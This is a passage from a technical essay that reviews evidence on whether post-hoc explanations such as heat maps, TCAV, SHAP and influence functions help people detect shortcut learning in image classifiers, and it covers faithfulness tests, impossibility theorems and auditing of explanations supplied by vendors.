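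A reviewer who checks only a few pictures can easily miss a rare fault. The copyright tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so a reviewer who looked at ten random horse pictures would have had an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. If the tag had been on only 1% of them, the chance would have been about 10%.

The other two kinds of explanation failed in a similar way. TCAV, a concept-based method, requires the tester to collect images that share a feature, then estimates how sensitive a class score is to that feature. When the researchers supplied tagged or striped images, TCAV revealed the fault and raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they supplied only images of the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, TCAV's results for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly.

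Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a chosen image. If the tester chooses a tagged X-ray, other tagged X-rays rank near the top, but the tester has to think to choose one. An inattentive tester might even find the list reassuring, because more of the top-ranked images belonged to the correct class when the model was faulty.

Adebayo and colleagues advise that anyone using heat maps to confirm a suspected shortcut should explain an image that contains the suspected mark, and should explain the score for the class that the mark favours. Heat maps were thus most dependable when testers already knew what to look for. Testers need them least then, because they can paste the mark onto some images and see whether the model's answers change, which is a better test. The researchers used this test to establish which of their models were faulty.

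### What reviewers did with the explanations

Similarity scores are not detection rates, so the 2022 team also recruited 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and told the rest nothing. Participants saw one kind of explanation, or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

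| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method was effective for people who had no warning, since a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. That seems slightly too harsh. Among people without a warning, those who saw only predictions rated the two models equally, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty one a point lower. This hesitation might be enough to prompt a test, but it would not stop a hospital from buying the model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting it. The figures are fairly rough, because people who had a warning but no explanation gave the faulty model a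 higher median rating than the sound one.

The 2020 team had run a smaller study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Most of those who saw heat maps from the model with a background shortcut said that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Even so, the model's median rating was 2 with two of the heat-map methods and 3 with the third, and some people still recommended it. Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, including one trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might not reject such models in a task where they don't know the right answers. Checking predictions also wouldn't expose a shortcut that gives correct answers on every picture the reviewer sees.

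Professional data scientists did not do much better with tables of data. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP to explain the model. The other six had a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built in six problems that data scientists commonly face, and participants found an average of 2.5.

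Even this figure overstates how often people found hidden flaws, because two of the problems did not involve one. Ten of the 11 participants realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight recognised that they could not improve it by studying 20 errors. The other four problems were flaws in the data. For example, the researchers had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Four people questioned the spike. Three noticed the arbitrary grouping of working hours, three noticed that two features recorded the same information, and one noticed duplicate job categories. Participants therefore made 11 of a possible 44 discoveries, or a quarter, even though the researchers had asked about each affected feature by name and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

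Participants often used the explanations to dismiss their doubts. One wrote of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Others trusted the tools because they were popular. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model ready for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant.

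### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study that tested explanations in conditions closer to their intended use. The researchers recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. They diagnosed two patients without AI. For another six they saw a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The predictions for three of these six patients came from an ordinary model, and those for the other three came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

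The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team thought these maps were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

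| AI assistance | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true benefit could be zero or well over half of the loss, so the study doesn't prove that heat maps are useless against bias, but a hospital would be unwise to depend on them.

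Jabbour and colleagues measured whether explanations protect clinicians while they are making a diagnosis, when a fault is harder to spot than in an audit. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, mixed in with ordinary ones. An auditor who laid out 200 heat maps from the same model might notice that the bones were bright in every elderly patient. The clinicians also had to infer from the bright bones that the model was responding to age.

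Heat maps may add little to doctors' accuracy even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

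### Information that people cannot see

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), which applied the similarity measures from the 2022 experiment to artificial heat maps. An ideal method that always highlighted the fault scored between 0.99 and 1, while a method that produced pure noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996. The measures could therefore barely distinguish a perfect explanation from a worthless one, at least for these simple images.

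Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a second machine-learning model. For each of three planted faults (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the reviewing model on explanations from 70 faulty and 70 sound models. It then had to judge from a single explanation whether an unfamiliar model was faulty, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

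With heat maps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes, depending on the fault, and about 99% to 100% for three-dimensional ones. For the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate when the image didn't contain the mark and belonged to an unaffected class. The researchers saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person. The classifier also beat guessing in every case with rankings of influential training images and with a concept-based method, though usually by less.

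So heat maps can contain evidence of a fault that human readers miss, but it is less clear that anyone could use this evidence to find an *unknown* fault. The classifier had learned from 70 models with the same fault it was meant to detect, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each fault. A hospital could do the same only for faults it had already thought of, and it could test for those directly. The method would be much more valuable if a classifier trained on models that relied on squares and stripes could also recognise a model that relied on something else, such as the shape of a scanner's border.

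### What a flag or a clean review is worth

None of these experiments gives the detection and false-alarm rates for real models in ordinary use, so the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that 20% of models contain a shortcut, and that a reviewer who reads explanations flags 30% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
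|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| No shortcut | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The probability that a model has a shortcut is then

$$P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{60}{140} \approx 43\%, \qquad P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{clean review}) = \frac{140}{860} \approx 16\%$$

A flag more than doubles the initial 20% probability of a shortcut, while a clean review hardly changes it. If the hospital follows up all 140 flags with a conclusive experiment, such as editing the suspicious part of the image, it will find 60 shortcuts. If it could run an equally conclusive experiment on 140 models chosen at random, it would find about 28. Flags are therefore a good way to decide where to spend a limited testing budget, even though most of them are false alarms.

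But 140 of the 200 faulty models would pass the review. Even if reviewers made their mistakes independently, a model would need seven clean reviews in a row before the probability that it relied on a shortcut fell below 5%. In practice it would need more, because reviewers looking at the same heat maps tend to miss the same things.

Changing the invented rates shows what would make a clean review more reassuring:

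| Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Chance of a shortcut after a flag | Chance of a shortcut after a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |

Eliminating false alarms would make every flag conclusive but would barely change the strength of a clean review as evidence. A more suspicious reviewer, as in the third row, finds twice as many faults but also causes many more wasted tests. Only a much higher detection rate without extra false alarms, as in the last row, would make a clean review good evidence of reliability. Until someone has measured such a rate for the kind of model a hospital is using, the hospital should give a clean review very little weight.

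### Better readers, better methods and other checks

Defenders of explanations can reply that most participants in these studies were poorly prepared. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, and both experience and accurate reading were associated with less willingness to deploy the model. This is some support for training readers. However, everyone in the survey saw a model built on flawed data, so it is unclear whether experienced people were better at recognising faults or just more reluctant to deploy any model. To find out, researchers would have to show them sound models too.

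A warning alone is not enough. In the 2022 user study, it lowered the faulty model's median rating from 3 to 2 among people who saw TCAV, but made no difference among those who saw SmoothGrad or influence functions.

Better methods might raise the detection rate. ACE, a version of TCAV, finds its own concepts by dividing images into segments, so the tester doesn't have to think of them. But when Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step on their marked images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. The systematic review describes a study of 118 people that compared LIME and another heat-map method with counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Participants understood the counterfactuals better and trusted them more. But trust is a poor measure of whether an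 explanation helps people find faults, since the data scientists who missed most of the planted flaws were also confident in what they saw.

A shared collection of faulty models would make it easier to compare methods by how many faults they expose. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a collection of decoy datasets and models with known bugs. It also warned that results from current evaluations might not hold in real use. If the collection also included sound models and several kinds of fault, testers could replace the invented rates above with measured ones.

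The most persuasive reply is that nobody should use explanations alone. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that explanations can be legitimate scientific tools despite being approximate, as long as researchers choose methods suited to the task and treat the results as hypotheses to test. Oh is mainly concerned with using models to learn about nature, but the argument also applies to finding faults in models. Lapuschkin and colleagues used their heat maps of horses to form a hypothesis, which they then tested.

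Explanations add more to other checks when they reveal faults that those checks miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hospital first tests its 1,000 models on data from elsewhere and finds 160 of the 200 faulty ones. If the 60 faulty models that the reviewer would flag are all among those 160, reading the explanations reveals nothing new. If the 60 include the 40 that the test missed, the two checks together find every faulty model. The second outcome is more likely when the models rely on a shortcut that also works on the outside data, such as a tag that every hospital prints on the scans of its sickest patients.

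## Do explanations describe the model correctly?

A heat map can fail to expose a shortcut because the reviewer overlooks the shortcut or because the map misrepresents the model. Better training for reviewers would not fix an inaccurate map. Researchers have developed several tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but the tests often give conflicting results.

### Checking without an answer key

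The X-ray formula with an opacity and a tag was short enough to check each explanation against. Nobody can make that check for a network with millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If researchers knew which pixels mattered to the network, they would not need a heat map. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem, and Oh, who defends post-hoc explanations, concedes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate them and still debate whether a single correct explanation exists.

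Whether an explanation is correct depends on the question being asked. In the X-ray example, the tag's Shapley value was 0.45 or zero depending on the reference image, and both values were right. An explanation can also be correct but useless. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation that merely repeats the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but adds no information.

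Researchers therefore check explanations indirectly. They change the model or its input in a way that should have a predictable effect on a correct explanation, then see whether it has that effect.

### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down until every layer was random, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images.

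Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed a lot in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the network. In maps from integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers, but the marking of pixels as counting for or against the label changed almost at once.

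A map that would look the same for any network gives a tester no information about this one. It can easily mislead people, because a sharp outline of a bird looks like evidence that the network recognises birds. Guided backpropagation showed a similar weakness in Adebayo's later experiment with hospital tags, where its maps for faulty and sound models resembled each other more than the other three methods' maps did.

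Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the scrambling test to rank methods. The test rewards maps that change, and nothing changes as readily as noise. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used was a standard index of image similarity. For a patch at the same position in maps $A$ and $B$, one factor of this index is

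$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the pixel values, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and $C = 0.0009$, the factor is then below 0.01, which counts as an excellent result. A method whose maps keep some structure, with a covariance of 0.04, would get 0.80 and look bad. A program that drew random dots would beat it.

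Binder and colleagues also argued that a correct map should sometimes stay much the same when the model is scrambled. Scrambling from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark until they are scrambled. Binder and colleagues also scrambled single layers of a ResNet, a common type of network in which signals can bypass layers, and found that the new output scores were still clearly related to the old ones.

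Binder and several of these colleagues helped invent LRP, which does poorly on the scrambling test, so they had a stake in the dispute. Their proof about noise is still valid. Their argument about early layers is a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps changed little even when every layer was scrambled.

The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that combined two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the scrambling test on these pictures because its maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed visibly from the maps of an untrained network. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, there may be little for any map to highlight except the bird. The test is therefore a reasonable way to reject a method for a particular kind of image, but passing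 it is only weak evidence in the method's favor.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, looked for the opposite fault, an explanation that changes although the model does exactly the same thing. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits from images whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel the change:

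$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T}m$$

Here $m$ is the shift, $w$ contains the weights of a first-layer unit, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the unit's constant term before and after the adjustment. The two networks have the same weights and give the same answers, so their explanations should match.

Maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation matched before and after the shift. Maps that multiply each gradient by the pixel's value did not. A network with a single input pixel shows why. If white is 1, black is 0 and the output is $0.8x$, this method gives a white pixel 0.8 and a black pixel 0. After the shift, white is 0, black is −1 and the output is $0.8(x+1)$. The network's outputs are unchanged, but the white pixel now gets 0 and the black pixel gets −0.8.

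Integrated gradients passed when the reference was the darkest possible image and failed when it was all zeros, because zero represents black in one encoding and white in the other. The user is arguably responsible for this failure, since each map correctly compares the image with the reference the user supplied. The problem is worse when users don't know that a method contains a reference, as may happen with LRP, which in effect compares the image with zero and also failed.

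Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to find the copyright tag on the horse pictures, so a method can evidently fail a faithfulness check and still provide a good hint. They tested the hint on edited pictures, which would have exposed it if it were wrong.

### Removing features and retraining

Another way to check an explanation is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. But accuracy may also fall because the classifier has never seen pictures with deleted pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a uniform colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the pictures being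 unfamiliar rather than from the missing information.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests explanations with a method called "remove and retrain", which deletes the pixels an explanation ranks highest and trains new networks on the altered images. The tests used three image collections, with between 10% and 90% of the pixels removed and five networks trained on each altered collection. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as pixels are removed. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

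The retrained network, however, is a different network and can learn from whatever remains. Suppose every scan with a tag also has an opacity, and the original network uses only the tag. A correct explanation ranks the tag's pixels first. When the researchers remove those pixels, the new network learns to use the opacity and stays accurate, so the correct explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features have this effect and suggest watching for a sharp drop in accuracy once every copy of the information has been removed. But shortcuts are often redundant in this way, so remove-and-retrain is better at finding where the data contain information than at finding which information a given network uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the method's scores are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

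Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test without retraining, hiding regions of each image behind a blurred copy to keep the pictures fairly realistic. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods, although the gradient methods had done better in the scrambling test. The table summarizes the four checks.

| Method | Scrambling the weights | Shifting the input | Hiding regions behind blur | Removing and retraining |
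|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Passes | Passes | Worse than guided backpropagation and LRP | No better than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails on ordinary photographs, passes on two-object pictures | Passes | Better than gradients | No better than random |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Depends on the reference | Worse than guided backpropagation and LRP | No better than random |
| LRP | Does poorly | Fails | Better than gradients | No result |

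Differences in the networks and images may explain some of the conflict. But Binder and colleagues got opposite rankings when they ran two of these checks themselves, so the checks probably measure different things. A hospital therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that an explanation method "passed a faithfulness test" unless the supplier names the test.

### How often methods disagree

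People who doubt one explanation often try another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Nearly all thought the scores given to features could not be compared between methods.

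Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features, and one of the measures was the share of the top five features that two methods had in common. This measure is too lenient for so few features, because two random choices of five out of seven have about 71% in common on average, and never less than 60%. The methods agreed less on the features' order and sign. In ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants.

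With news stories, most pairs of explanation methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 top-ranked words, though only about 2% would match by chance in a 44-word sentence. With photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image patches in nearly the same order (correlation 0.90). The rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

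Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because they are wrong. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed. A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as a feature changes, whereas integrated gradients divides a total change in output among the features, so the two need not rank features the same way. The methods disagreed even about logistic regression, whose formula is simple enough to read directly.

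In practice, people often don't know which of these questions they want answered. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

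### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some of the tasks people use them for. People often quote the theorem without its conditions, which matter a good deal.

It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but plain gradients do not.

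The theorem applies only if the models come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. This includes neural networks of moderate size but not linear models. The features must also take more than a few values, so the theorem does not apply to the yes/no X-ray formula. The question must be about how the output changes as one feature varies within some range around its present value, and some of the reference data must lie outside that range.

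Suppose the tag can now vary in brightness from 0 to 1, the reference has no tag, and the scan in question has a tag of brightness 0.8. With only one feature, every complete method gives the tag the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. These are four possible models:

| Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly brighter tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
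| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.6 | Raises the output |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Lowers the output |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | Raises the output |

Three models with the same attribution respond to a brighter tag in three different ways, and a model with an attribution of zero responds most strongly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, such examples exist for any behaviour the user wants to detect.

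They state the result in terms of a test. A user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model responds to the feature. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" for the least favourable model that does respond, and specificity is the chance of a correct "no" for the least favourable model that doesn't. For any rule the user might adopt,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

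Someone who ignores the attribution and says "yes" 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 20%. This is what "random guessing" means in the theorem, and no way of reading the attributions guarantees a better combination of the two. Both figures are for the least favourable model, so attributions might still work well for the models that training usually produces.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could show how a network's output responded when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. The image results are hard to apply to shortcuts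 such as a scanner tag, because each feature was a single pixel, and testing for a tag requires knowing how the output responds when hundreds of pixels change together.

The tester usually also wants to know what happens when the tag is removed. In the example, the output would fall by exactly 0.6, the tag's attribution. That number is useless, though, for predicting the effect of a small increase in brightness. When several features interact, attributions are only a rough guide to the effect of removal, but the theorem does not show that they are no better than guessing at it.

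Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For a single feature, they give a procedure that never raises a false alarm. With $n$ runs, its chance of detecting a response is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ is how far the feature may move, and $L$ is a limit on how fast the output can change. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten pixels at once Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 to exceed 90%. A computer can manage that easily, but someone still has to pick the ten pixels. Repeated runs can establish whether a suspected tag matters, but they don't give the tester a reason to suspect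 it.

### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues ask a more general question: does an explanation narrow down what the model might be? They start with a set $\mathcal F$ of models that someone considers possible. Seeing the output $f(x_0)$ for one case rules out the models that would have given a different output. Seeing the explanation $E$ as well leaves

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal F : g(x_0) = f(x_0),\ E(g,x_0) = E(f,x_0)\}$$

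They call the explanation informative if this set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the set of models consistent with the output alone. Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. If it doesn't fall, the remaining models are as flexible as before, and the explanation hasn't really narrowed down how the model treats other cases.

How much a gradient tells us about a model depends on which functions the model could be. If we know the model is a straight line, its value and gradient at one point determine the whole line. If the line could also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient may reflect only a wiggle, so we can't infer the trend from it. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and informative when there are limits on how steep its slope can be and how quickly the slope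 can change.

SHAP can have the same problem, even though it uses much more of the model's behaviour. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case. A decision tree of unlimited depth can produce the given SHAP values through its outputs for those inputs, whatever it outputs almost everywhere else. SHAP is therefore uninformative for such trees, but it becomes informative if their depth has a known limit.

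Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations give no tangible information unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region. That seems too strong for real models, because a trained network is not an arbitrary function, and they mention that engineers can build accurate image classifiers with low curvature. They also cannot yet measure how much information an explanation carries. Their theorems do establish that an explanation's value depends on an assumption about the model that the explanation itself cannot support. A hospital that generalises from a gradient map assumes that the model is smooth, and it needs separate evidence for this.

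Some explanations need weaker assumptions because they cover a whole region of possible inputs. For example, a program might find a change to a patient's record that alters the diagnosis. If it could guarantee that no smaller change would do so, the explanation would be informative even for very complex models. Practical programs search for a nearby record with a different diagnosis but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

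### Agreement in error

Since nobody has an answer key, Schuster and Boge propose judging explanations by their consistency. They adapt an idea from the philosophy of science, that a result deserves more trust when several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. They set out two criteria:

- *Explanation method robustness.* A single method gives similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for different ones.
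- *Explanatory robustness.* Several methods with the same goal give the same explanation for the same case or model, and different explanations for different ones.

Schuster and Boge require a method to meet the criterion for single methods before its agreement with other methods counts. They interpret failing the scrambling test as a failure to distinguish different models, and failing the input-shift test as a failure to treat similar cases alike. The demand for *different* explanations is meant to catch methods that agree regardless of what the network has learned, as two edge detectors would about every photograph of a bird.

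Agreement between explanation methods is strong evidence that they are correct only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of two methods correctly identifies the most important feature 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one of ten wrong features at random. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right feature in 49% of cases and on the same wrong one in 0.9%, so a feature they agree on is right about 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time, so the second method adds no evidence.

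Popular methods often have much in common, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. LIME and Kernel SHAP, whose explanations had a correlation of 0.90 on photographs, both hide parts of the input and fit a weighted sum to the outputs. In the X-ray example, integrated gradients and Shapley values both gave the tag a score of zero when the reference also had a tag, and both would have led an investigator away from the shortcut.

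Developers can also control how much explanation methods agree by making agreement one of the goals of training, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This may be useful if it leads to models that are easier to describe, but the agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

The requirement that similar models get similar explanations can conflict with faithfulness if "similar" means having similar outputs. If tags and opacities always occur together in the available scans, a model that uses only the tag and a model that uses only the opacity can give the same output for every scan. The criterion would then require similar explanations, but a faithful method should give different ones. Schuster and Boge allow comparisons that consider a model's structure, which would help, but they leave the details open.

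*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are closely correlated and equally good models use them differently. In the example, a faithful ranking puts the tag first for one model and the opacity first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it can stay faithful only by leaving the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. When a hospital receives a retrained version of its model, the explanations may therefore change even though the accuracy does not, and the change may correctly reflect how the new model uses the features.

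Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. Studies have shown that failing their criteria is a bad sign, but nobody has measured how much more often explanations that meet the criteria are correct. Researchers could measure this with models whose workings they know, such as the ones with planted faults.

### Explanations from an interested supplier

The explanations discussed so far were produced by people who wanted to learn the truth about the model. But a company selling a diagnostic model, or a bank defending its refusal of a loan, has a stake in what the explanation shows. Whoever supplies an explanation can make it misleading on purpose, and the people who receive it may have no way to tell.

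However, a supplier doesn't need to falsify anything. In 2022, Sebastian Bordt, Ulrike von Luxburg and two colleagues examined explanations in settings where the provider and the recipient have conflicting interests. Günther and colleagues, including Bordt and von Luxburg, cite this work as finding that post-hoc explanations do not serve their purpose in many legal contexts, that they are sensitive to parameter choices, and that different methods tend to give widely different results. The provider normally chooses the method and its parameters. In the X-ray example, a seller who took the background data from an archive with tags on 90% of its scans could report a value of 0.045 for the tag instead of 0.45. Every number would be correct, and the seller could defend the archive as the natural comparison.

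Even a modest amount of choice can be enough. Suppose a shortcut is missing from the top features in 30% of defensible explanations, and a supplier can try six of them. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one omits the shortcut is

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 88\%$$

With two reference datasets for each of the six methods, it would be about 99%. Real methods resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower. But a buyer who sees only the chosen explanation can't tell whether it was typical or the most flattering of twelve. The buyer also can't show that the supplier chose wrongly, because no rule establishes which method was right.

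Buyers can limit this discretion by naming the method, the reference and the cases before anyone computes an explanation, much as medical researchers register in advance which outcome a trial will measure. This would stop the supplier from choosing among the results, but it would not make the explanation faithful.

An auditor might instead collect many of the supplier's explanations and look for contradictions. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Robi Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, *Auditing local explanations is hard*, which showed how difficult it is to check explanations after the fact. Suppose each explanation is a simple formula that predicts the model's score from age and blood pressure, and the supplier says it holds for all patients who match the explained patient on 20 yes/no attributes. To check one patient's explanation, the auditor needs another patient who matches. If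 every attribute splits the population evenly and independently, only one patient in $2^{20}$, or about a million, will match. The auditor would need records for about 3.1 million patients to have a 95% chance of finding a match.

Checking the supplier's explanations as a whole is easier, because any two matching patients will do. Among $n$ patients, the expected number of matching pairs is about

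$$\frac{n^2}{2 \times 2^{20}}$$

so 25,000 records would contain about 300 pairs. If the formulas held up in all 300, the auditor could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such comparisons would reveal a contradiction. With 40 attributes instead of 20, though, the same audit would need about 26 million records. The more local the explanations are, the fewer patients each one covers and the harder it is to catch a false one.

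All of these numbers are for an auditor who can only collect records of the model's past predictions. An auditor who can run the model doesn't need matching patients, and can instead change the blood pressure in one patient's record and see whether the score moves as the formula predicts. A hospital negotiating with a supplier should therefore prioritize permission to run the model on altered records over an explanation with every prediction.

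## Can explanations show where a model should not be used?

Before a hospital uses a model on a new group of patients, it needs to know whether the model will be reliable for them. Suppose a perfectly faithful explanation shows that the model relies on the tag in the corner of a chest X-ray to predict pneumonia. The hospital still has to find out whether new patients with tagged scans are more likely to have pneumonia. That depends on how staff use the scanners, which an explanation of the model doesn't cover.

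### What reliability and faithfulness leave open

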